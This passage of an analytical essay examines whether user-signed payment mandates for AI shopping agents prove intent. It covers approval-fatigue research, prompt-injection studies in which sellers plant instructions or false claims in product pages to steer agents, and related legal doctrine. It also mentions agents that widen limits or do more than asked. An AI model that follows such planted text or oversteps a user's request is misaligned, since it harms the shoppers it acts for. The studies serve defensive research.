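The researchers also had their 22 participants watch recordings of Operator and stop it when they disagreed. Compared with when participants worked alone, avoidance of manipulation rose on ten tasks, stayed at 100% on four and fell on two. For the advertising checkbox, it rose from 45% to 82%. But participants looked mainly at whatever the agent was doing, and reported noticing manipulation slightly less often than when they worked alone.

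The site's log would show a ticked box and a completed subscription. Under the reasoning in *Maggi*, the user authorized the subscription and probably the terms needed to get it. The advertising consent was optional, so the site would find it much harder to show that permission to subscribe covered it. But to win that argument, the user would need a record of what they had asked the agent to do.

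### Logging what the agent accepts

The Legal Context Protocol, an open standard, is meant to supply part of such a record. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) reports that the protocol stores the terms a merchant offered and those the agent accepted, and that it halts high-value or unfamiliar purchases until a person approves them. PYMNTS gives the example of a person asking an agent to book a vacation for under $3,000. That person has approved a budget, but not every choice the agent makes within it.

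This would settle some disputes that a payment mandate can't. If a shop changed its returns policy on the 19th, the log could show which version the agent accepted on the 18th. For this reason, FBT Gibbons recommends saving the exact terms at the time of purchase. It also recommends logging the user's instructions separately from the system's inferences, and the merchant's terms separately from those the agent accepted. In the boots example, such a log would show that the user said "about $150" and that the system inferred $220.

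Users don't learn about an arbitration clause just because it is logged, however. For a routine purchase that never triggers the halt, the log would prove only that the agent accepted the clause, and a court would still have to decide whether the user's instruction covered it. When the protocol does stop a purchase, the user can object before the agent commits them. Whether they notice the clause depends on the approval screen, where a designer can put it above the button or behind a small gray link.

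## Do people notice when what they approve is wrong?

Few people open a shop's terms and conditions, but a mandate is much shorter. The mandate for the boots has four terms, which fit on a phone screen, and the user could compare them with the original request in perhaps ten seconds. Researchers have been testing whether people make this kind of comparison since banks began asking customers to confirm payments by text message.

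### Account numbers and spending limits

In those systems, the customer enters a transfer on a computer, and the bank texts back the amount, the destination account and a code. Typing the code into the website confirms the payment. If malware on the computer has redirected the money, the text shows the wrong account number, and an attentive customer can stop the transfer.

*An Experimental Investigation of the Usability of Transaction Authorization* (AlZomai, Alfayyadh and colleagues, 2008) tested this method on people who played customers of a simulated online bank. Some of the confirmation messages contained an altered account number. *Display Security for Online Transactions* (Alzomai, Alfayyadh and Jøsang, 2010) reports that 21% of these participants missed a change to half of the digits, and that 61% of the attacks succeeded when only one digit in eight was different. Participants had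 to copy the code from the same short message, so they must at least have looked at it. The bank takes the copied code to mean that the customer intends to confirm the payment.

Digits are about the hardest thing to compare, and people would probably do better with a product name and a price. But a careful drafter lists exact item numbers in a mandate, and hardly anyone would notice if one were wrong.

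Kiljan, Vranken and van Eekelen (2016), in *User-friendly Manual Transfer of Authenticated Online Banking Transaction Data*, object to the basic design because the customer has to process the same information twice, and the bank's security depends on how well they do it the second time.

Cryptocurrency wallets are a closer comparison to open mandates, because they often ask users to let another program spend their tokens later, up to a limit. In *What I Sign Is Not What I See*, Qin and Duan (2026) surveyed 50 people, most of them experienced wallet users. When asked what they look at before signing, 78% mentioned the amount and 71% the recipient's address. They rarely examined the expiration time, although they rated it fairly easy to understand. A user could therefore miss the 30-day expiration time in the boots mandate even if the screen stated it plainly.

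In a follow-up, 30 people looked at simulated requests and chose whether to sign them. They rated a request for unlimited spending as clearly riskier than one for ordinary spending, but 40% signed the unlimited request and 43% signed the ordinary one.

Qin and Duan then ran a larger experiment with people who had used such wallets before. On a copy of a standard wallet screen, 36.5% approved an unlimited spending permission, compared with 9.8% of those who saw a plain-language explanation and a colored risk label. (The paper reports 128 participants, but these percentages and the statistical tests fit about 103.) Some of the 63.5% who refused on the standard screen were probably just cautious about everything rather than aware of the danger, because the same group also refused 38.5% of harmless login requests.

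### The hundredth prompt

People pay less attention to something they have seen many times, which psychologists call habituation. In a 2018 study, Anthony Vance and colleagues scanned people's brains and tracked their eyes while they looked at security warnings over a five-day working week. Attention to the warnings fell with repetition and partly recovered between days, but still declined over the week. In a separate three-week field experiment, people installing phone apps became much less likely to heed warnings about risky permissions.

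People do heed some web browser warnings, and the design and context make a large difference. Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt analyzed over 25 million real warnings in 2013 and found that people clicked through about 70% of warnings about insecure connections in Chrome, but only a third in Firefox. For warnings about malware and phishing, the rate was below a quarter in both browsers. These rates are well below the familiar claim, repeated by Wang, Li and Tian (2026) in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, that people click through more than 90% of warnings about insecure connections.

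Approval requests from agents seem likely to fall at the bad end of this range, because they are frequent and nearly always harmless. Wang and colleagues found that 15 of 21 agent systems ask for approval while the agent works, and they estimate that a single programming task can trigger dozens of requests.

### What users of coding agents approve

The largest numbers come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which traditionally asked before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests. A later Anthropic post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), reports 97%.

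A 97% approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are safe and someone who read every request might approve just as many. Users also reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before it starts work, so they don't approve everything by reflex. That is mildly encouraging for open mandates, since an open mandate looks more like a plan than a single command. But people may reject a plan because they have changed their minds, not because they have found a mistake.

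Anthropic also tested directly whether people notice errors. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks, and partway through each session the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, which is broadly consistent with the research on habituation.

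Anthropic published this result to justify replacing most requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in a test environment, with none of their own files at risk. Developers protecting their own work would presumably do better, but they would have to do several times better before their approval was good evidence that they had read the command.

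Many users have told agents not to ask for permission. In Anthropic's data, 62% of users had used a mode that skips all requests or told the agent to stop asking about commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with requests turned off. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a study of a different permission system, found that 13 of its 16 participants used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss requests, and only three read them carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) traces this habit partly to requests that show a command without its effect on the user's files. User review played a part in 105 of the 290 reports it analyzed, and automatic approval in 80.

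*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against treating repeated approvals as a preference, since they may reflect fatigue or pressure to finish. A wallet provider that sees a user approve 30-day mandates for a year should be equally careful before making 30 days the default. Several of the study's participants also described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than anyone had asked, which resembles what happened with the canvas shoes.

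Automated checks can also misjudge what a user has approved. Anthropic tested one on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, and it missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't clearly given it permission to overwrite the project's history.

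### Plans that look reasonable

An error is easiest to catch when it conflicts with something the person remembers. If the mandate for the boots listed $2,200, most users would probably stop, since the amount is the detail that wallet users most often say they check. A ceiling of $220 is harder to catch because it looks like a normal price for boots. The user has to remember saying "about $150" and decide that $220 is too far from it. An omission is harder still, because the screen wouldn't show that a fourth shop sells the same boots for $140.

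Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched 12 employees of a large technology company use an agent that operates a web browser. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed answers were wrong. The most common problem, in six cases, was that the agent estimated the youth price because it couldn't find it. Three people noticed, but none of them got the correct answer. Only two noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents pay a different price.

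The same researchers then showed 12 people finished answers with three kinds of summary. Participants recognized wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% of the time with a list of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between the summaries, so the gap is only suggestive. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the process looked reasonable. One participant complained that the citations covered only sources the agent had visited, so users couldn't check the answer against others. In a final study, again with 12 people, an improved display helped participants find errors faster but did not make them meaningfully more accurate, and it made them more confident when they missed an error.

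*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) used a much larger sample of 248 people, who worked with an agent on six everyday tasks, including payments and travel bookings. The agent wrote a plan for each task, and the plans for the three riskiest tasks contained flaws. Depending on the task and the group, between 3% and 27% of participants recognized that a flawed plan was untrustworthy, while 75% to 97% correctly judged a sound plan trustworthy. Most people trusted the plan they saw, whether or not it was flawed.

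About half of the participants could edit the plans. Editing helped a little on one flawed plan, which combined two actions in a single step and caused the agent to skip a transaction. With editing, 10% to 13% of participants got the right result, compared with none without it. But editing made all three plans that were already sound worse on average. On a travel task, the plan was fine but the agent tended to pick an itinerary that didn't match the request. Participants who could step in and correct the agent got the right result about 22% of the time, compared with about 5% for the others. Most participants therefore failed to correct the booking even when they had the request and could change the itinerary.

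Programmers might do better, since checking is part of their job. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers six tasks each to do with a coding agent. Sometimes the agent's code was correct, sometimes it failed an automatic test, and sometimes it passed the test but broke one of the written requirements. The researchers had told participants that code could pass the test and still be wrong.

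Participants readily identified the failures that the test flagged. They fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden defects, and in 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Those who found a defect had spent nearly twice as long on the task. A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but briefly: they fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task immediately after one, and just one of 11 if a correct task came in between. (These numbers are too small to lean on heavily.)

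The automatic test in this experiment is fairly similar to the constraint check on a mandate. The canvas shoes passed every constraint, and a user who sees "purchase matches your mandate" has little reason to look further.

### Rules made in advance

None of these studies compares approving each purchase with approving limits beforehand. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) comes closest. Its 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of email and travel. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action, and another decided only the cases a model passed on to them. The third wrote standing rules first, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and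 reading private data.

People who decided every action blocked about 60% of the unrequested ones, while those who set standing rules blocked about 40%. The rules themselves caused little of this difference. The second group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most decisions during the day, and when asked, they approved more of the unrequested actions than the people who decided every action.

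| Unrequested action | Approved by people asked about every action | Approved by people whose own rule was "ask" |
|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 61% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 61% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 65% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 74% |
| Post publicly that the user is traveling | 21% | 48% |

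Part of this gap arises because people who had chosen "never" for private data didn't see the requests, so they are not counted in the right-hand column. But that can't explain all of it, since the group with standing rules let more through overall. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel that the agent was already under control. Yan also added late recruits only to the group with standing rules, so the assignment was not fully random.

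Approving an extra isn't always an error, either. Some people may have wanted travel insurance, especially when they were spending imaginary money. But if an agent adds insurance to a cart and the user approves it, the signed record will look the same whether the user wanted the insurance or had stopped checking for unrequested items.

The experiment provides less evidence about open mandates than its design would suggest, because so few participants were willing to commit to a rule. Their reluctance is still informative, since an open mandate requires the user to set limits in advance, and these participants mostly put off that decision when they had the choice.

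### Signed consent forms

Medical researchers have measured the gap between signing and understanding for decades by quizzing patients after they consent. A 2015 review by Nguyen Thanh Tam and colleagues combined 103 studies of people who had agreed to join clinical trials. About three quarters understood that they could leave at any time. Only about half understood that chance would decide their treatment, and 55% could name at least one risk. Matthew Falagas and colleagues reviewed studies of surgical patients in 2009 and found that overall understanding was adequate in fewer than a third of the studies.

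Some of these people may have understood the information and later forgotten it. Consent forms are also longer and more technical than a mandate for boots, and patients are often frightened when they read them. But a patient usually has a doctor or nurse to answer questions, and far more reason to pay attention than someone buying boots. All the participants had consented, so a researcher couldn't tell from their consent which half knew about the random assignment.

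### Does signing make people more careful?

Lawmakers have often assumed that signing makes people stop and think. Some evidence suggests that electronic signatures do this less well than ink, though it comes from tests of honesty rather than attention. In experiments published in 2015, Eileen Chou let people earn more by overstating their own performance. Those who had signed electronically, for instance by ticking a box or entering a PIN, cheated more than those who had signed by hand. Chou attributes this to electronic signatures giving people a weaker sense of being personally present in the document. If that is right, touching a fingerprint sensor may not feel like much of a commitment either. Chou did not test whether people who sign by hand find more mistakes in what they sign.

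A better-known paper, published in 2012 by Lisa Shu and four colleagues, reported that people were more honest on forms if they signed at the top, before filling them in, instead of at the bottom. Part of the evidence was mileage that customers had reported to a car insurer. In 2020 the same five researchers and two others announced that they could not reproduce the effect. Outside researchers then showed that the insurance data was fabricated, and the journal retracted the paper in 2021. The paper therefore gives no support for putting the approval step above the terms of a mandate.

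### When it makes sense not to check

Approving a mandate without reading it carefully can be reasonable. Suppose one mandate in 200 contains a mistake that costs the user $60, and a careful reading takes two minutes. Even a user who caught every mistake would save an average of only 30 cents per mandate, or $9 per hour of reading. If the shop gives refunds, the saving is smaller. Many people would reasonably prefer to approve quickly and return the occasional bad purchase.

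Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users before their experiment. Several said they checked less when a task was unimportant or the system had done well so far, and one said they would not use the output directly for high-value work. Experiments with simulated purchases may therefore underestimate how carefully people would check a real purchase, such as a $3,000 vacation.

This defense works well for groceries, but it depends on people knowing when to slow down. Some interviewees admitted that when they were busy, they stopped checking without realizing it, and the programmers who missed hidden defects were mostly confident that there were none. Agent purchases are not always small, either, since Forter's average order was $218. And a refund helps only if the buyer notices the problem. A buyer will notice canvas shoes the first time it rains, but may never find out that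 another shop sells their $210 boots for $170.

The defense also makes the signature less informative. If sensible people approve small purchases without reading closely, a merchant can infer from the approval that the user accepted some risk of a mistake. The approval is only weak evidence that the user had considered the word "footwear" and agreed to canvas.

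## Can the choice be manipulated before the signature?

Anyone who approves a mandate without checking it closely is relying on the drafter. This is the basis for the main objection to calling mandates proof of intent, which is that signing only moves manipulation to an earlier moment. The argument has four steps:

1. The signature protects the mandate from later changes.
2. Before the signing, the drafter decides what the mandate contains.
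3. Anyone who can influence the drafter can therefore influence the mandate, unless the user notices the problem and refuses to sign.
4. If the user does sign, the signature protects the distorted mandate just as well as it would have protected an accurate one.

Nearly all the disagreement is about whether users reliably catch bad drafts before they sign. If they did, it would matter little who had influenced the drafter. But in most of the experiments on approval, many people missed errors that looked plausible.

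*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) analyzes version 0.2 of AP2 and lists 48 threats to it. The paper concludes that valid signatures don't ensure that a purchase reflects the user's intent if someone has manipulated what the agent read beforehand. One of its security requirements is that shops and payment companies enforce the limits in an open mandate, but it adds that enforcing those limits doesn't ensure they match what the user wanted.

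As a defender of mandates could point out, this is true of every signed document. A landlord's lawyer decides what a lease contains, and the tenant's signature protects the unfair clauses along with the fair ones. But a tenant knows that the lawyer works for the landlord, while a shopper thinks of the agent as their own. An agent is also easier to manipulate than a lawyer. It reads a great deal of text by strangers while it works, and a sentence on a product page may cause it to rewrite an order.

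### Misleading without a false word

A drafter can distort a choice without lying. Every entry in the boots mandate could be accurate, and the user could still get a bad deal.

| Method | What the user sees | What the user doesn't learn |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out options | Three named sellers | A fourth shop sells the same boots for $140 |
| Setting wide limits | A ceiling of $220 | $165 would have been enough |
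| Choosing defaults | An expiry date 30 days away | Nobody chose 30 days with the trip in mind |
| Order and wording | "Includes room for tax and shipping" | Tax and shipping come to about $15 |
| Turning a wish into data fields | "Footwear" | The agent has dropped "waterproof" |

Aviv and colleagues demonstrated how a seller can get a user to approve too high a spending limit. The user asks for one camera and wants to spend no more than $50. The seller writes in its terms that the purchase may need authorization for up to $80, and quotes a price of $50 to $80 without naming who will receive the money. The agent copies this into an open mandate with an $80 ceiling and no restriction on the payee. The screen shows the ceiling and the lack of a payee restriction but presents them as normal checkout allowances, and the user approves. The seller then charges $80 for the $50 camera.

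In this demonstration the screen hides nothing and every signature is valid. But the attack also needed a fault in a second program, which should have stopped any draft that went beyond the user's request. A recent change to that program's instructions let it accept deviations that the context seemed to justify. Aviv and colleagues ran everything on their own test system because no complete public AP2 deployment existed, so the demonstration shows that the attack is possible but not that it is common.

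An agent can also widen a mandate without outside influence. The same researchers list the case of an agent that fills in missing limits instead of asking the user, which is how the boots mandate came to last 30 days.

The loss from turning a wish into data is different because even a perfectly careful drafter can't always avoid it. This gives a dishonest drafter a good excuse. If someone asks why the agent dropped "waterproof", its provider can truthfully answer that AP2's standard constraints have no field for it.

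### An agent's own habits

The boots mandate could result from an honest mistake, text that a seller planted, or a provider's arrangement with sellers. The signed record could be identical in all three cases.

Honest mistakes include consistent biases as well as random slips. In 2025, Amine Allouah and colleagues had AI agents shop in a mock online store where the researchers could change each product's position, price and ratings. The agents' choices depended strongly on where a product appeared on the page, and different models favored different positions. Agents tended to avoid products tagged "sponsored" and to prefer those the store endorsed. The same year, Microsoft researchers simulated a market of buying and selling agents. The buying agents strongly favored the first offer they received, so replying quickly gave a seller 10 to 30 times as much advantage as making a better offer.

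Both studies used models that are now old, and position biases may well have changed since. But the studies show how a mandate can favor certain sellers without anyone planning it. Suppose an agent fills its list of permitted shops with the first three that respond. The user sees three reputable names and cannot tell that the agent chose them for speed.

A bias that many users' agents share can also do more damage than one careless human assistant. If a widely used model tends to pick items in the top left corner of the page, sellers will soon discover this and compete for that corner.

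### Text planted by a seller

A seller can also influence the agent deliberately. For *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) built a working shopping system around the mandates in AP2's first version. All its agents ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. In every trial, the user asked for a new pair of basketball shoes for outdoor use.

The product that the researchers wanted to promote ranked first in none of 10 trials with ordinary product descriptions. When they planted instructions in its description, it ranked first in all 10. In six of those, the ranking clearly contradicted something the user had asked for. The signed mandates remained valid throughout because the attack did not touch any key or signature.

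This is a small experiment on a single task with an older model. Ten successes in ten trials are consistent with a true success rate as low as about 70%. The study also measured ranking rather than purchases, and in this version of the protocol the user still had to approve the cart. A user who read past the first result could have chosen other shoes. Still, the difference between 0 and 10 is very unlikely to be chance, so the planted text did affect what this agent recommended.

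In *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) ran a much larger test on the sample code for AP2 version 0.2. They examined both the recommendation and the signed cart, and compared planted instructions with planted factual claims, such as that a cheaper product was no longer available.

Planted instructions corrupted the signed cart in 56% of 50 scenarios on a small Google model that AP2's sample agents use. That is the rate for an attacker who has practiced, because the researchers had refined the wording over three rounds, raising the success rate from 14%. A factual claim led that model's successor to recommend the more expensive of two products in 73.3% of 90 scenarios.

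Sellers' factual claims are probably a more serious problem than instructions in product descriptions. Developers can train a model to ignore the instructions, but a shopping agent can't buy boots without relying on some of what sellers write about stock and specifications.

Resistance varied greatly between models. The factual claims worked between 23% and 73% of the time on 17 Google models, 41% of the time on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and only 1.2% of the time on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which declined to recommend the unfamiliar expensive brand, asked the merchant whether the cheaper product was really unavailable, or suggested a third option. So the weakness isn't inherent in language models, and newer models may have less of it. However, shoppers can't easily find out how well their own agent resists, because neither price nor general ability predicted resistance well. Google's more capable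 Pro models did worse than some of its cheapest ones.

Louck and colleagues also tested Google's consumer assistant. When they pasted the claim into the chat, the assistant rejected it in all eight trials. When the assistant fetched a web page containing the same claim, it recommended the more expensive product in all 12 trials. It never recommended that product in 12 trials with a version of the page without the claim. The assistant's protection seems to have covered text entered in the chat but not text it read on the web, where a seller's text would be.

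After the agent had made its choice, nothing in the record showed a problem. The researchers took 68 carts from successful attacks and ran checks that compare a signed cart with the shop's listing. All 68 passed. Each cart contained a real product at its displayed price. The false claim was on the product page, and none of it was included in the mandate.

### A provider paid by sellers

In the third case, the company that runs the agent has a financial reason to favor some sellers, and it can do so without an attack because it writes the agent's instructions. If sellers pay different sales fees, the company earns more when the agent prefers the ones that pay most. Meta plans a sales fee for Muse, but it may be the same for every business, and such a fee doesn't prove that the agent favors anyone.

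Models generally follow such instructions. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers gently nudged 23 leading models toward sponsored flights. Most of the models recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. The newer study reproduced the main result on ten open-source models, then tested how users could counter it. Asking for a table, in a request of about 30 tokens (roughly 20 words), reduced sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average and eliminated them on two OpenAI models.

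This is encouraging because it suggests the models still had access to a fair comparison and would provide it on request. But users have to suspect something before they think to ask. Someone who trusts the agent to find walking boots probably won't ask it for a table of boots it didn't recommend.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured the effect on people in two experiments with 2,012 regular e-book readers. Each reader picked a book from a large catalog to receive afterward. The researchers had randomly designated one book in five as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models. Participants then said whether they had noticed any promotion and, if so, which books they thought the system had favored.

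| Interface | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page that ranked sponsored books higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with "Sponsored" labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

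Order alone made little difference to these readers, since someone choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time. What the chatbot wrote about the books had a far larger effect. The labels and the warning barely helped, and the difference between 61.2% and 55.5% was not statistically significant. This suggests that adding the word "Sponsored" to the approval screen would do little to protect shoppers.

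It is less clear whether the readers were worse off. After choosing, they could swap their book for a dollar, and those the chatbot had persuaded kept theirs about as often as the others. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by only about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups. Perhaps the chatbot helped people find merit in books they would have overlooked. But many books can satisfy the same reader, whereas a pair of boots either keeps water out or doesn't. The sponsored books were also chosen at random, so the chatbot's enthusiasm was no guide to which book would suit a reader.

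In this experiment, each participant made the final choice and knew which book they would get. If they had signed a mandate for it, the record would have been accurate and good evidence of agreement, and even of understanding. But it would not have included the conversation that led 61% of one group to choose a sponsored book.

### When the draft changes the wish

Checking a mandate means comparing it with what one wants. That works less well if the agent has already influenced what the user wants.

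In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant the researchers had configured to favor one side. The assistant affected both the opinions in the posts, as judged by 500 other people, and the opinions the writers reported in a survey afterward.

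Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, then ran two experiments with 2,582 people who wrote about other social issues. Biased suggestions again moved people's attitudes toward the assistant's position. Most participants didn't notice the bias, and warning them about it before or after they wrote did not reduce the shift.

These were essays about public issues, and nobody has shown that the effect is as large for boots. Still, drafting a mandate with an agent is similar in that the agent proposes the words and the user accepts or changes them. If the agent remarks, before it writes anything, that serious walkers usually spend $200 to $250, a user who began with $150 in mind may come to think of $220 as moderate. They then compare the mandate with what they now want and find that it matches.

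People are supposed to change their minds when they learn something. If boots that keep water out cost $200, an agent that points this out is doing its job. Whether it is advising or manipulating the person depends on whether the information is true and whether the agent left out anything important. The person could sign the same $220 ceiling in either case, so the signed record can't show which one happened.

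### AP2's reply

AP2's designers don't claim that their protocol prevents any of this, since they assume that any agent may be compromised. AP2's security page lists planted text as a threat that can lead an agent to choose malicious products or make poor purchases.

The protocol limits that threat in two ways. The merchant's signature guarantees that nobody has altered the offer, so the agent can't invent a product or a price. Ordinary code also checks the constraints before the payment goes through, so the worst-case financial and logical impacts are "strictly bounded" even if the model chooses badly.

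This is a reasonable approach to security. Banks likewise limit daily cash withdrawals because they can't prevent every theft. It's also safer than giving an agent a stored card with a $10,000 credit limit, since a manipulated agent could in principle spend it all.

Louck and colleagues tested the idea by applying two of AP2's constraints, a list of permitted payees and a price ceiling, to successful manipulations of 27 models.

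| What the manipulation did | Number of cases | Did the constraints stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sent the payment to the attacker | 634 | Yes, the payee list stopped all of them |
| Raised the price above the listed one | 534 | Yes, if the ceiling matched the price in the request |
| Added an unrequested item without raising the total | 597 | No |
| Promoted a more expensive product | 567 | Yes with a tight ceiling, no with a generous one |

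The constraints did very well against outright theft but less well against a bad choice from a permitted seller, which is the threat AP2's reply is supposed to cover. An exact shopping list should also catch the unrequested items, but the test didn't include one. The agent writes the ceiling, and the result for expensive products depended entirely on how tight it was.

A constraint also has to be in the mandate before anyone can enforce it. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026) lists unenforced payee constraints as one of three gaps in the AP2 specification itself. Recipients must check a payee list if the mandate contains one, so the gap presumably matters most when the agent leaves the list out, as in the demonstration with the $80 camera.

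This makes AP2's reply somewhat circular. The constraints are meant to limit the harm from an agent that may be an attacker, but that agent drafts them. The reply works only if the user checks the constraints, or if the agent was honest while drafting them and came under someone's influence later.

The price ceiling matters most for the worst case, and it is also the limit people are most likely to check. In practice, spending is bounded by the highest ceiling the user will approve without becoming suspicious. For someone who asked for boots at "about $150", that could easily be $220.

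### What a $220 mandate can lose

If a user pays a price P for something worth V to them, they lose P − V. The mandate caps P at $220, and V can't be less than zero if the user can throw the item away. The loss on one purchase is therefore at most $220, as AP2 claims.

The table shows some losses within that bound, assuming that suitable boots are worth $150 to the user, canvas shoes are worth $60, and nobody gets a refund.

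| What the agent buys | Price | Worth to the user | Loss | Loss across 50 such mandates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable boots, slightly overpriced | $165 | $150 | $15 | $750 |
| Suitable boots from the most expensive shop | $220 | $150 | $70 | $3,500 |
| The canvas shoes | $210 | $60 | $150 | $7,500 |
| Something useless | $220 | $0 | $220 | $11,000 |

All of these purchases would pass the check on the boots mandate, as long as the useless item counted as footwear.

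Fifty mandates is about one a week for a year, which would not be unusual for someone who buys most things through an agent. The protocol doesn't limit total spending across mandates. AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines a budget constraint, but it applies only to repeated spending under a single mandate. A user who signs 50 separate mandates for $220 has authorized up to $11,000, and no shop needs to know about the other 49. A bank or wallet might notice the pattern, but AP2 doesn't require either to check for it.

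A manipulated agent could try to exceed the $220 limit on an open mandate by using it at all three permitted shops, spending $660 in total. AP2 instructs the agent not to sign a second purchase until it has a receipt showing that the first was rejected, and requires developers to protect those receipts from the language model. It allows the payment companies to reject overlapping purchases but doesn't require them to. The limit therefore holds if the wallet rejects a second use, and otherwise depends on the agent provider's software.

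The $11,000 case is very unlikely, because most people would stop using an agent after one or two useless parcels. The $15 case is more worrying. The boots are fine, the price is believable and the user has no reason to complain, so it could happen 50 times. It's also more attractive to a provider that earns money from sellers. If a million users each overpaid by $15 once a month, each would lose $180 a year and together they would lose $180 million, all under valid mandates. AP2's bound protects each user from a large loss on one purchase, but it doesn't limit what a provider can gain from small losses across many users.

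Lowering the ceiling to $165 cuts the most that the user could overpay for suitable boots from $70 to $15, and the worst-case total across 50 mandates from $11,000 to $8,250. But more purchases would fail. Boots at $155 with $12 for shipping would exceed the ceiling by $2, and a user who is away can't approve the difference.

A spending ceiling does not limit the losses that follow a bad purchase. If the canvas shoes spoil a $900 walking trip, the agent has still spent no more than the $220 the mandate allowed.

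### Moved, narrowed or merely documented?

Most influence on buyers already came before the decision to buy. Shops arranged their shelves and advertisers shaped people's wishes long before anyone signed a mandate. But mandates make it much harder to interfere after the signature, for example by changing the price or redirecting the payment, so a dishonest seller has more reason to concentrate on the agent.

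With an open mandate, the choice can also be manipulated after the signature. The user signs on the 5th, but the agent doesn't choose the boots until the 18th. A seller's text can influence that choice too, as long as the result stays within the mandate's limits. Louck and colleagues haven't yet tried their factual claims in a live test of AP2's sample agent for these purchases. Even a perfectly drafted open mandate would therefore leave room for manipulation, and wider limits would leave more.

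How well a mandate limits manipulation depends on the source of the influence. A payee list and a price ceiling are a nearly complete defense against an outside thief. They limit the gain of a permitted seller who plants text to the difference between a fair price and the ceiling, or to the whole ceiling if the goods are worthless. They protect least against a provider paid by sellers, because the provider controls the agent that sets the limits and may also run the screen that displays them.

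When influence stays within the limits, the mandate mostly documents the result. In a single dispute, that record will tend to help the shop or the provider, since it shows that the user approved a $220 ceiling. Many records together could be more useful to shoppers. One generous ceiling looks like a harmless allowance for shipping, but if an agent's ceilings were 40% above what users had asked for across 10,000 mandates, and its purchases regularly came close to those ceilings, the pattern would be hard to explain as caution. An investigator would need the users' original requests to make that comparison, and AP2's standard mandates don't include them.

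## When does the law set aside a signature that someone else procured?

The duty to read binds people to terms they never looked at, but they can sometimes undo a contract by showing that someone improperly led them to sign it. English judges have asked "how the intention was produced" since at least 1807. Lord Nicholls quotes the phrase in *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001), decided by the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court. A mandate records the user's approval but not the conversation that led to it, so any evidence of manipulation would have to come from elsewhere. The result may depend on whether the user or the drafter has to supply that evidence.

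### Four ways out

| Ground | What the signer must normally prove |
|---|---|
| Misrepresentation | The other party made a false statement of fact, and it led the signer to agree |
| Undue influence | Someone misused their influence over the signer to get the agreement |
| Mistake about the document | The document does something essentially different from what the signer believed, and the signer was careful |
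| Unconscionability | In most American states, both the way the parties reached agreement and the term itself were unfair |

Courts can undo a contract over an important false statement even if the speaker believed it, so it would be no defense that a language model can't intend to deceive anyone. But silence usually doesn't count as misrepresentation, so an agent that leaves the cheapest shop off its list probably hasn't misrepresented anything.

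It also matters who made the statement. If a shop's page falsely claims that a cheaper pair of boots is sold out, and the agent relies on it, the user has a decent case against the shop. If the agent invents the claim that no boots under $200 keep water out, the shop has done nothing wrong. Lord Nicholls explains that English courts have traditionally let a signer out of a contract because of an outsider's misconduct only if the other party knew about it. The sale would therefore stand, and the user would have to pursue the agent's provider.

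Undue influence can take the form of threats, but it can also arise when one person trusts another to look after their affairs and the other puts their own interests first. The signer has to prove it, but if they show that they trusted the other person with their financial affairs and that the transaction calls for an explanation, the other person normally has to provide one. For a few relationships, such as solicitor and client or doctor and patient, courts assume the influence without proof. The House of Lords has recognized that a person may fully understand a large gift and still make it under undue influence.

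Mistake about the nature of the document is much harder to establish. Lawyers call this defense *non est factum*, Latin for "not my deed". According to Connell's *Not My Doctrine?*, it was originally available only to blind or illiterate people who had relied, without carelessness, on someone's seriously flawed explanation of the document.

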